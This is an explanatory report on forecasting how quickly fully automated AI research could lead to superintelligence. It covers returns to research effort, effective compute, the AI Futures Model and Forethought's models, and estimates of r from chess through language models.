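# Leading indicators of how fast automated AI research reaches superhuman systems

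## What is being predicted, and what makes a good early sign?

AI companies increasingly use their AI systems to help build the next generation. If AI comes to do all AI research, progress could speed up sharply, since each system would be a better researcher than the one that built it. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Some researchers expect this process to lead within months to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Others expect it to take many years, or to stall until companies have far more computing hardware.

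Nobody can observe the length of that interval yet, but people can observe quantities that ought to bear on it, such as how much of the research AI already does, how much extra progress extra research effort produces, and how far research depends on computing power for experiments. Economists call such quantities leading indicators. Building permits, for example, tend to rise before construction does. A good leading indicator would help governments and companies judge, before full automation, whether they will have months or years to respond to what follows.

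### From automated coder to superintelligence

The milestones below come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Milestone | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Automated coder | A leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would sooner rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
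| Top-expert-dominating AI | The AI equals or beats leading human experts at virtually every cognitive task |
| Superintelligence | The AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The plain wording in the first two rows comes from more recent sources. The automated coder's is from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the superhuman AI researcher's is from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The model uses more exact definitions. An automated coder, placed in a present-day company and using 5% of its computing power, could keep the coding going as fast as the human coders would without AI. A superhuman AI researcher must also have research taste, which is skill at judging which research ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Using 1% of the company's computing power, it must match a staff in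 which everyone judges as well as the best researcher there. Superintelligence must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

The interval begins at full automation of AI research, when AI could replace every human researcher at an AI company, and ends at superintelligence. Of the milestones in the table, the superhuman AI researcher is closest to the start.

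Published forecasts often cover a different interval. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describe the *AI 2027* takeoff as running from full coding automation to superintelligence, all within 2027. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's own estimate was a 30% chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. Some of that time would be spent automating research taste, so his chances of reaching superintelligence within one or three years of full research automation should be at least as high.

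Definitions of the milestones have also changed. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a superhuman AI researcher had to do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The later model dropped the speed and number requirements, which had both been thirtyfold. An easier milestone arrives sooner, which by itself makes the time from it to superintelligence look longer. Forecasts also differ in their endpoint. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long it would take for progress to run ten times faster than today, which may not coincide with superintelligence.

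### How AI research could feed on itself

Chan and colleagues, from universities, AI companies and policy institutes, describe a feedback loop. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, because each running copy is in effect another researcher and newer copies work better and faster. The larger workforce then produces better AI.

Chan and colleagues' estimate of the workforce's size shows why the loop could matter. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with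 the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ now.

The figure assumes that AI of expert quality will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If the first such systems needed a thousand times more, the same computing power would support only about 20,000 of them, which would still be a large research staff. Better software would then reduce the computing power each one needs. Chan and colleagues expect that, at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

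A sudden increase in research labour would speed up progress at first. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether each round of improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next round quicker. Researchers express this as the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds its pace if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on, but those feedback loops are slower. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and some improvements to an already trained model take much less time. Once a better chip design reaches factories, they need many months to produce a useful stock of chips. Building new chip factories takes years. Software work is also likely to be automated first, because it is entirely virtual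 and AI companies have direct access to their own data and workflows.

For this reason, much of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, a large acceleration from better software alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) acknowledges that companies would keep adding chips, but assuming a fixed stock isolates the feedback loop that could run fastest.

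Forecasters often put hardware and software progress on one scale, called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Training compute is the computing power used to train a model, and software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of it yields. Effective compute is the product of the two. If a company trains a model with three times the computing power of its last one, and better software makes each unit count for four times as much, effective compute rises twelvefold. Analysts measure efficiency by how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach an old standard of performance. OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012. The method works less well for things that no earlier system could do at all. Forethought gives the example of ChatGPT, which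 OpenAI created by adapting an existing model to hold useful conversations. There is no obvious way to express that gain as a reduction in computing power. This is a problem for forecasting superintelligence, which by definition involves new capabilities.

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the loop or stop it:

- Diminishing returns: researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.
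- Compute and data: experiments need computing power and training needs data, and neither may grow as fast as the automated workforce.
- Hard-to-automate tasks: a few tasks that AI cannot do could hold up all the rest.
- Slow processes: some steps, such as long training runs, take time however many researchers are available.

### When it starts and how long it lasts

Discussions of AI timelines often conflate when AI research will be fully automated with how long it will then take to produce superhuman systems. A measure that helps predict one can be almost useless for predicting the other.

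The clearest case is time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model extends the trend in time horizon on coding tasks to the level its builders think an automated coder requires, so the trend strongly affects the forecast date. But Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. After the model reaches the automated coder milestone, time horizon keeps rising but is no longer "directly relevant to the results", which depend instead on how quickly research taste improves and how efficiently AI does the coding.

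Two worlds could have exactly the same trend in time horizon up to full automation, but good research ideas could soon become scarce in one and remain plentiful in the other. Fully automated research could start on the same date in both, then take ten years to reach superhuman systems in the first and one year in the second. Nobody could have predicted that difference from time horizons alone.

If AI masters coding early, that is only weak evidence that superhuman systems will follow quickly. In the 2025 model, progress fed on itself at least as strongly as *AI 2027* had assumed in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where AI mastered coding in 2027. Part of the reason is that some of the same factors determine how much automation helps before and after that milestone, but the builders also wrote certain correlations into the model by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the builders, doubts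 the overall pattern. He suggests that a later start could bring a faster takeoff because companies would have much more computing power by then.

The newest forecasts date different milestones separately. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish two uses for the data they want companies to report. Data on bottlenecks and returns to research effort would help estimate how likely an explosion is, while data on AI's share of the research and the pace of progress would help detect that one had begun.

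### Four tests for an early sign

A measure deserves weight as an early sign of the interval's length to the extent that it passes four tests.

1. People can observe it before full automation. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, point out that tests of AI capability can give early notice, because systems become able to do a task before companies rely on them for it. Hiring is a late sign, since a company could sideline its researchers before it changed whom it employed. Some capability tests may come late too: results on setting the direction of research might show little until shortly before full automation.

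2. It has a causal link to the interval. A change in the quantity should change how long the interval lasts, through a mechanism that still operates once AI does the research. The forum post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* rates the speed-up from automated coding as a weak signal for this reason, because research taste will probably be the main constraint by then.

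3. Analysts can measure it with tolerable error. How much error is tolerable depends on the distinction at stake. An estimate of 1.2 for the returns to research effort says little if the true value could as easily be 0.8, since progress accelerates in one case and slows in the other. The inputs are also hard to separate. AI companies have added researchers and computing power at the same time, so a rise in output could come from either.

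4. Rival views predict different values for it. A growing share of AI-written code surprises almost nobody, so it cannot tell a believer in rapid takeoff from a sceptic.

The value of an early sign depends on its causal link to the outcome, as the debate under the forum post shows. One commenter argued that a software explosion would depend on some mental resource that AI can expand and human organisations cannot, such as the ability to reach good designs from very few experiments. Records of human research would then be no help in predicting an explosion, just as data from before COVID-19 existed can't show how fast it spreads. The post's author replied that early automated research will probably resemble a very large human workforce, so if the returns to human effort are too low to start the loop, that should count against an explosion. This reply is persuasive for the period just after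 full automation, but much less so for later stages, when AI may work in ways that no human team has.

### Why new data may not settle the dispute

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), grew out of a workshop CSET held in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off with AI still short of humans in some key areas. According to the report, it may be impossible to tell from the evidence in advance which group is right, because each can use its own assumptions to explain away results that seem to favour the other.

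Toner and colleagues give two examples of evidence that can be read either way, one showing a weakness and the other showing progress. AI models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools and predict that AI will catch up quickly once they improve. If AI instead takes over a growing share of research tasks, the person who expects fast progress can argue that each automated task speeds up the automation of the next. The other can reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so getting through them quickly only means that progress will stall sooner.

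Behind the disagreement lie four pictures of how automation could unfold:

- Explosion: AI does more and more of the research, productivity rises tenfold and then a hundredfold, and the remaining obstacles soon fall.
- Fizzle: automation spreads in the same way, but the extra research yields too little to sustain the process, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- Amdahl's law, after a principle in computer science about the limits of speeding up only part of a system: AI takes over coding and experiments, but overall progress waits on work that it cannot do, such as devising whole new research programmes.
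- Expanding pie: progress may be very fast, but it keeps calling for new kinds of contribution that only humans can make.

Events since the workshop only partly support the finding. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he expected little empirical evidence about takeoff speed in the coming year, and that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than better numbers. Yet in November 2026 he and his colleagues changed their forecasts sharply, chiefly because of a report on the pace of progress at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Before that, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Data can evidently change forecasters' minds, but this group already shared a model, the start date moved most, and they reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong. Their shift is weak evidence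 about whether the same data would move someone who starts from the Amdahl picture.

Some observations should count against one side or the other. According to the forum post, if progress kept accelerating after chip supplies neared their limits, that would be strong evidence for a software-driven takeoff, since more computing power could no longer explain the acceleration. On the Amdahl picture, AI's share of research tasks can rise while the overall pace barely changes. If humans keep moving into new kinds of research work that AI cannot do, that favours the expanding-pie view.

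Explosion and fizzle are the hardest pair to tell apart in advance. In both, AI takes over more of the work and researchers get more done, so measures of automation alone could look the same until late in the process. They differ in how much further progress each addition to research effort produces.

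## How do the measured quantities turn into a length of time?

Whether AI research can keep accelerating depends on how much progress extra researchers bring, and on how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. A short equation from the economics of innovation combines the two, and most forecasts of the interval rest on some version of it. Chan and colleagues write it as follows, where ^ means "to the power of":

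dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is the amount of research labour, with a better or faster researcher counting as more than one. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which fixes how long software takes to double:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how extra labour affects the growth rate. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, the growth rate less than doubles, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

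The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and a company's research staff never grows, each doubling of its software takes twice as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues note the same tendency in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers.

### Why full automation closes the loop

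While humans do the research, E depends mainly on hiring, and better software does little to raise it. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A.

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. If better software halves the computing power each one needs, the same chips can run 2,000. So when A measures how efficiently AI runs, E rises in exact proportion to A.

Better software can also make AI more capable instead of cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, but they call this "potentially questionable". The assumption may well underestimate that number, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Relatedly, the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a model in which AI only gets cheaper to run describes an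 explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence.

If E equals A times some constant k, the growth rate becomes:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If the two are equal, every doubling takes the same time. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so the threshold between speeding up and slowing down is r = 1.

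Researchers prefer the ratio to the difference because they can estimate it from the history of human research. If research labour grows steadily for long enough, software ends up growing λ/β times as fast. So r is also the number of times that software doubles for each doubling of research input. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Its threshold is also 1, but its other values don't match.)

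### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research, so r is about 1.39. Each time software doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or 2.01. Together these make the growth rate 1.31 times as high, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

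The calculation uses 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. The first nine take about 17 months in total. By then software is 512 times as good as at the start, and progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

Only the 17-month duration in the table below comes from Chan and colleagues. The others are new calculations that use the same formula with different values.

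| Returns to research effort | Each doubling compared with the last | Nine doublings | Nine doublings, starting five times faster | Twenty doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r ≈ 1.39 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | 76% as long | 17 months | 3.4 months | 19 months |
| r = 1 (λ = β) | Equally long | 40 months | 8 months | 90 months |
| r = 0.7 (λ = 0.7, β = 1.0) | 123% as long | 107 months | 21 months | 102 years |

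To calculate the interval, a forecaster also needs to know how many doublings separate full automation from superintelligence, which nobody has measured. The column for twenty doublings shows how much this number can matter. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million AIs that think four times faster. Each would surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. With training compute fixed, a million-fold increase means twenty doublings of software efficiency.

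If r stays at 1.39, the last eleven of twenty doublings take less than two months in total, so it hardly matters whether superintelligence is nine doublings away or twenty. At r = 0.7, those eleven doublings take more than ninety years. Uncertainty about what superintelligence requires is therefore a very large problem unless one is confident that r is well above 1.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ and β were both half as large as in the example, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and the first nine would take 25 months instead of 17.

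In the example, where r = 1.39, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues say that real constraints rule this out, and that r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical limits. They add that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few percent a year.

Ord shows that the infinity comes from treating progress as continuous. In practice AI improves in steps, because each system has to be built before it can help build the next. If each step takes some minimum time, progress can still grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. This also bears on the 17 months, because from the third doubling on, software doubles in less than the roughly three months that training a leading model now takes.

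A λ of 1.40 is also odd. Ord's version of the equation, which goes back to 1995 work by the economist Charles Jones, takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the researchers made progress 2.64 times as fast. Computing power was growing over the same years, so the estimated effect of researchers probably includes progress that chips made possible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the historical r too high for a period when chips are fixed.

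### How fast progress starts

The 17-month figure assumes that the first doubling happens at today's pace. But full automation should suddenly increase research labour, which would make the first doubling faster. The formula divides every duration in the table by this initial speed-up, whatever the value of r, so if software progress starts five times faster, each duration becomes five times shorter.

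The size of the jump depends first on how many AI researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, assumes that all the company's capacity for running models goes to research, leaving none for customers.

Research does not speed up in proportion to the size of the workforce. If a company with 2,000 researchers suddenly had the equivalent of 20 million, a λ of 1.40 would imply progress about 400,000 times faster, a speedup found in no serious forecast. The simple equation leaves out the compute that experiments need. If the supply of compute were fixed, most of those researchers would be waiting for chips.

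Forethought's version includes experiment compute. Research effort depends half on labour and half on compute, and λ is 0.6, so doubling the number of researchers working in parallel raises the pace by only 23% (2^(0.6 × 0.5) = 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). With that exponent, an increase from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would speed up software progress about 16-fold. If the true workforce were 2 million or 200 million, the speedup would be about eightfold or 32-fold. A tenfold error in the headcount therefore becomes a twofold error in the speed, and the forecast is much more sensitive to the exponent than to the number of tokens.

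The speed-up also depends on whether the extra labour comes from more researchers or from faster ones. Forethought defines full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, but having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5, because a fast thinker does not duplicate anyone else's work. Together, the two multiply the pace by about 15. This difference can't be seen in Chan and colleagues' workforce estimate, because a hundred slow workers and one very fast worker can generate the same number of tokens.

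Forethought compares this figure with others from people who work on AI:

- Five AI researchers, when asked directly what such a workforce would do to the overall pace of AI progress, gave answers from 2 to 20, with an average of 5. Software accounts for about half of progress, so this corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software.
- The same survey asked about each source of speed-up separately, such as having fewer bugs or running smaller experiments. The answers then implied a 28-fold speed-up in software.
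- Researchers whom the *AI 2027* team interviewed thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow them down by 40%. With some further assumptions, this gives a factor of 21.

These estimates are guesses about a situation nobody has experienced, and the gap between 10 and 28 came from changing the question. Forethought settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Its median is below all of these estimates because it expects less capable AI to have made some of the easy gains before full automation arrives.

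Forethought measures the speed-up against the pace of 2020 to 2024. If AI has already doubled the pace of software progress by the time full automation arrives, an eightfold speed-up leaves only a further fourfold increase. Earlier acceleration therefore brings full automation closer, but also makes the jump in pace at that point smaller.

### Forethought's three parameters

The initial speed-up is one of three main parameters in Forethought's model. The second is r, for which the model uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The third is the distance to the limits of software, meaning how far efficiency can improve before no better algorithm or training data is possible.

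To estimate that distance, Forethought compares AI with the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations, and Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10^28. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, AI training could become between a hundred and a million times more efficient (two to six factors of ten) before it matched human learning. It could then improve further, because people spend little of their time studying what is relevant to their work, much of what they study is badly explained, and the brain is limited to slow, local connections. For reasons like these, Forethought adds another four to ten factors of ten, for a total of six to sixteen.

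Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals six to sixteen years of progress at that pace. The estimate is the weakest of the three. Forethought admits that it involves a fair amount of guesswork and that gains of this size would be much larger than any on record. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold gain in algorithmic progress.

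In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, reaching zero at those limits. At the median values, r drops from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered about a sixth of the distance to its limits, measured in orders of magnitude, and progress then slows down again. Even before that, acceleration is mild. Each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the previous one, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' example. Even if r were 2.5, which is near the middle of the cases where progress accelerates, software would have to double about five times for the pace to double once.

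The interval is short in Chan and colleagues' example because progress keeps accelerating, and in Forethought's median case mainly because progress starts fast. Estimates of r are therefore the most important indicator for someone who accepts the first explanation, while someone who accepts the second has more reason to track how much AI labour speeds up research and how far experiment compute limits that speed-up.

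Forethought ran the model many times with parameter values drawn at random from their ranges, and counted how often the software explosion produced a given amount of progress in a short time.

| Years of AI progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 | About 20% | About 10% |

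These are years of overall AI progress, to which software and computing power have contributed about equally. The model holds computing power fixed, so three years of progress require six years' worth of software gains. It also assumes that nobody pauses the work, for safety or any other reason.

The results do not include a probability for superintelligence, but they limit what it could be. Greenblatt guesses that superintelligent researchers correspond to a million-fold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress. The chance of fitting six years of progress into one year must lie between the chance for ten years (20%) and the chance for three (60%). Even this wide range depends on Greenblatt's guess being right.

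Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. When AI's contribution was made to build up gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, because that version starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement. Allowing for retraining hardly changed the results.

### From coding to research taste to takeoff

Forethought's main calculation begins at full automation. The AI Futures Model, the source of the milestones from automated coder to superintelligence, simulates the whole path from present-day AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that presented the model, divides this path into three stages: automating coding, automating research taste, and the takeoff that follows.

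The same formulas apply throughout. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments a company runs. Its research effort is that number multiplied by its research taste, the value it gets from each experiment. Research effort raises software efficiency through an equation of the same form as Chan and colleagues', including a β for ideas getting harder to find. This raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding and improves its research taste, so research effort rises again.

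The first stage ends with an automated coder. The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute that takes, which its builders originally based on the trend in time horizon alone. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added AI companies' revenue and their preferred measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A simplified calculation converts coding uplift into a length of time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 for an automated coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. For the excess to grow from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

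In the second stage, AI's taste catches up with that of the best human researchers. This stage is shorter if automated coding greatly speeds up research, if AI's taste is already good when the stage begins, and if taste improves quickly as effective compute grows. The model measures AI's taste on a human scale, which originally had a researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues getting 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces researchers as its taste surpasses theirs, beginning with the weakest, so the company's average taste improves slowly at first and then faster.

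By the third stage, AI does all the research. Further gains in coding matter less and less because the company has limited compute for experiments. A fast takeoff then depends mostly on whether taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If it does, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the last, even without extra compute or better coding. The builders call this a taste-only singularity.

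The condition is the r = 1 threshold applied to the quality of research judgement ("taste") instead of the number of researchers. In the model's median case, each doubling of effective compute produces about 0.25 doublings of taste, while β is about 0.32. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.79, which is below 1, so there is no taste-only singularity, and each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings take less time.

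Forethought and the AI Futures Project use almost the same mathematics, but their central estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, at 1.2 and the equivalent of 0.79 respectively. They disagree about how much improvements in AI contribute to research. Forethought converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers. The AI Futures Project considers this an unnatural unit and instead estimates how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. Neither conversion has much direct evidence behind it, though tests of research taste could eventually help resolve the disagreement.

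Even without a taste-only singularity, the AI Futures Model can produce quite fast takeoffs, because companies keep adding compute and coding still helps a little. With Lifland's settings at the end of 2025, it gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Judgement therefore added 17 percentage points to the published three-year forecast. A later version of the model simulates training runs, which lengthens the takeoff somewhat.

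The forecast from a model with this many parts can also depend heavily on a single parameter. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter that sets whether each doubling of time horizon is easier than the last can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler alternative does not use time horizon or separate coding from research taste.

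The same parameter also affects the interval indirectly. When a reader of the 2025 post changed it from 0.90 to 1.00, the time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's builders, attributed most of the increase to the later starting date. In the model, compute grows more slowly in later years, so a takeoff that starts later gains less compute from new chips. A change in the time-horizon trend can therefore lengthen the forecast interval without any new evidence about takeoff.

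Forecasters can also use measurements to rule out simulations. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Without changing the model's settings, they kept only the simulated histories that matched this figure. They then also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, which constrained how fast the speedup was growing. This made the forecast slower, because the typical history that reached 1.7 had risen more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

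This method can only choose among histories that the model already produces. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of histories had an acceleration of 1.7 or more by that month. The filtered forecast therefore rests on a few unusual combinations of settings, which may match the data for the wrong reasons if the model's structure is wrong.

### Which measurement informs which parameter

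| What people can observe | Parameter it informs | Bearing on the interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in software efficiency compared with growth in research labour | Returns to research effort, r | Whether each doubling is shorter or longer than the last |
| Current rate of software efficiency gains | Length of the first doubling, before any initial speed-up | Lengthens or shortens the whole interval in proportion |
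| How much less researchers achieve with less experiment compute | Weight of labour relative to compute | Changes both r and the initial speed-up |
| Tokens a company can generate, and tokens needed for a day's research | Size of the automated workforce | Changes the initial speed-up, but much less than in proportion |
| Labour uplift and AI's share of research work | Nearness of full automation | Mainly the starting date, and how much of the speed-up is still to come |
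| AI-attributed acceleration | Which simulated histories remain plausible | The starting date, and indirectly the parameters that govern takeoff |
| Time horizon | Effective compute needed for an automated coder | Mainly the starting date |
| Scores on tests of research taste | How fast taste improves with effective compute | Time from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher, and whether takeoff accelerates |
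| Efficiency of human learning compared with AI training | Distance to the limits of software | How long any acceleration can last |

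## Are returns to research effort high enough for progress to feed on itself?

Nobody can tell yet, because most central estimates of r, the returns to research effort, lie between 0.8 and 2, and most of their ranges include 1, the threshold for acceleration. Correcting for the growth of computing power over the same years can lower an estimate to well below 1, but including kinds of progress that the estimates miss can raise it above 1 again.

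### How researchers estimate r

Researchers choose a field and measure two things: how fast its software has become more efficient, and how fast the research effort behind it has grown. They then fit the growth equation to the data. If both have grown at steady rates for long enough, this amounts to a division:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Forethought gives a rough estimate of r for computer algorithms of all kinds. On large problems, the median family of algorithms has become 28% more efficient each year. Between 1970 and 2014, programming jobs in the United States increased twelvefold and computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, which is growth of about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Forethought rightly puts little trust in this figure, since most programmers do not invent algorithms and nearly half of the algorithm families had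 hardly improved.

The division also overestimates r when efficiency gains are slowing down and underestimates it when they are speeding up. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, warns that simple division probably overstates the returns in computer chess by a lot. With enough data, researchers can fit the equation to a field's whole history instead of to two averages.

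### Estimates from chess to language models

Chess has the best data of any software field. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Its 2024 paper, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, estimates r, the returns to research effort, at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

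Taken at face value, this leaves about a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1. But developers may also run more tests when good ideas are coming in, so that effort partly follows progress instead of causing it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could not correct for that.

In other fields the only figure for progress is an average growth rate over several years. Epoch AI therefore started from a broad range of plausible values for r and updated it on a single data point, with the number of people publishing in the field as the measure of effort. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the exercise and added language models. (Chan and colleagues describe their measure of effort as the number of authors, but Ho and Whitfill's own appendix says they counted papers.)

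| Field | Epoch AI, 2024 | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.58–1.08) | – |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.82–2.42) | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 (0.46–3.67) | About 1.2 (0.38–2.71) |
| Language models | – | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 (1.28–6.90) | – |
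| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 (0.25–3.10) | – |

The brackets give 90% intervals, with the one for chess calculated from its standard error. Language models are the most relevant field because companies are most likely to use them to automate their research. The interval for language models lies just above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration. However, that estimate rests on a single data point, which can't show whether the equation fits the field at all, so Epoch AI gave more weight to chess.

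Values above 1 are not unusual for a technology. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though it suspects both are too high. Epoch AI reports estimates of only 0.25 to 0.32 for the United States economy as a whole.

Forecasters have to choose one of these numbers, or a range. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, uses a default of 1.25, which it describes as typical of the software fields in the 2024 survey. The survey's estimate from the best data, which came from chess, was 0.83. In a model that started from 0.83, software progress would slow down after full automation unless companies kept adding chips.

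### What company data show

Counts of papers are a poor measure of the effort that goes into leading AI models, so Ho and Whitfill also tried data from OpenAI, covering the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their figures are continuous growth rates, on which 1.1 means tripling in a year:

- Software efficiency grew at 1.1, or about threefold a year. This is an estimate for language models in general, not for OpenAI's alone.
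- Staff grew at 0.85, or about 2.3-fold a year.
- Spending on compute grew at 1.3, or about 3.7-fold a year.

Ho and Whitfill combined staff and compute into one measure of research effort, assuming that a company's spending on each reflects how much it contributes. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which gives compute a weight of 59%. Another calculation, which includes pay in shares but counts only research staff, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used two-thirds.

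The table applies their figures in three ways. They wrote out the formulas for the second and third rows, and the first row is added for comparison.

| Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Efficiency growth divided by staff growth alone | 1.1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.29 |
| Efficiency growth divided by combined growth of staff and compute | 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96 |
| The same, but with compute fixed from now on | 0.96 × ⅓ ≈ 0.32 |

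The value of r falls in the second row because research effort grew faster than the number of staff, and again in the third because only labour can grow in a software intelligence explosion. If labour has a weight of one-third, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total research effort by just 26%.

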